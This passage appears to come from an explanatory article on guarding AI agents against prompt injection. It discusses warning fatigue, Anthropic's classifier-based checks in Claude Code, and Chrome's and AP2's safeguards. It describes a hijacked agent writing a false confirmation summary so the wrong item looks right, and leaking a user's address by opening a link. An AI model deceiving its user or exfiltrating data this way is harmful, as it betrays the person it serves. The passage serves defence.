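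A common objection is that people approve such requests without reading them. Research on browser warnings partly supports this. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently take some warnings seriously, but they are likely to stop paying attention to one that appears often and usually turns out to be harmless. Google's default of stopping for cookie notices could make this worse by getting Priya used to dismissing her agent's questions.

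Anthropic relies more on software for routine decisions. The default mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, now checks incoming text for injections and uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both. Users have fewer questions to answer, but they may not notice the classifier's mistakes.

A confirmation also fails to protect the user if a hijacked agent writes the summary, because the agent can describe the wrong cartridge as the right one. Chrome avoids this for some payments by asking the user to complete the last step on the shop's own page, and AP2's signed purchase records rely on a screen that the model doesn't control. Other harmful actions look too ordinary for a person to judge. An agent can leak Priya's address by opening a link that contains it, and she would see only another page loading. Chrome handles that case without asking her,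 by restricting model-written links to known public URLs.
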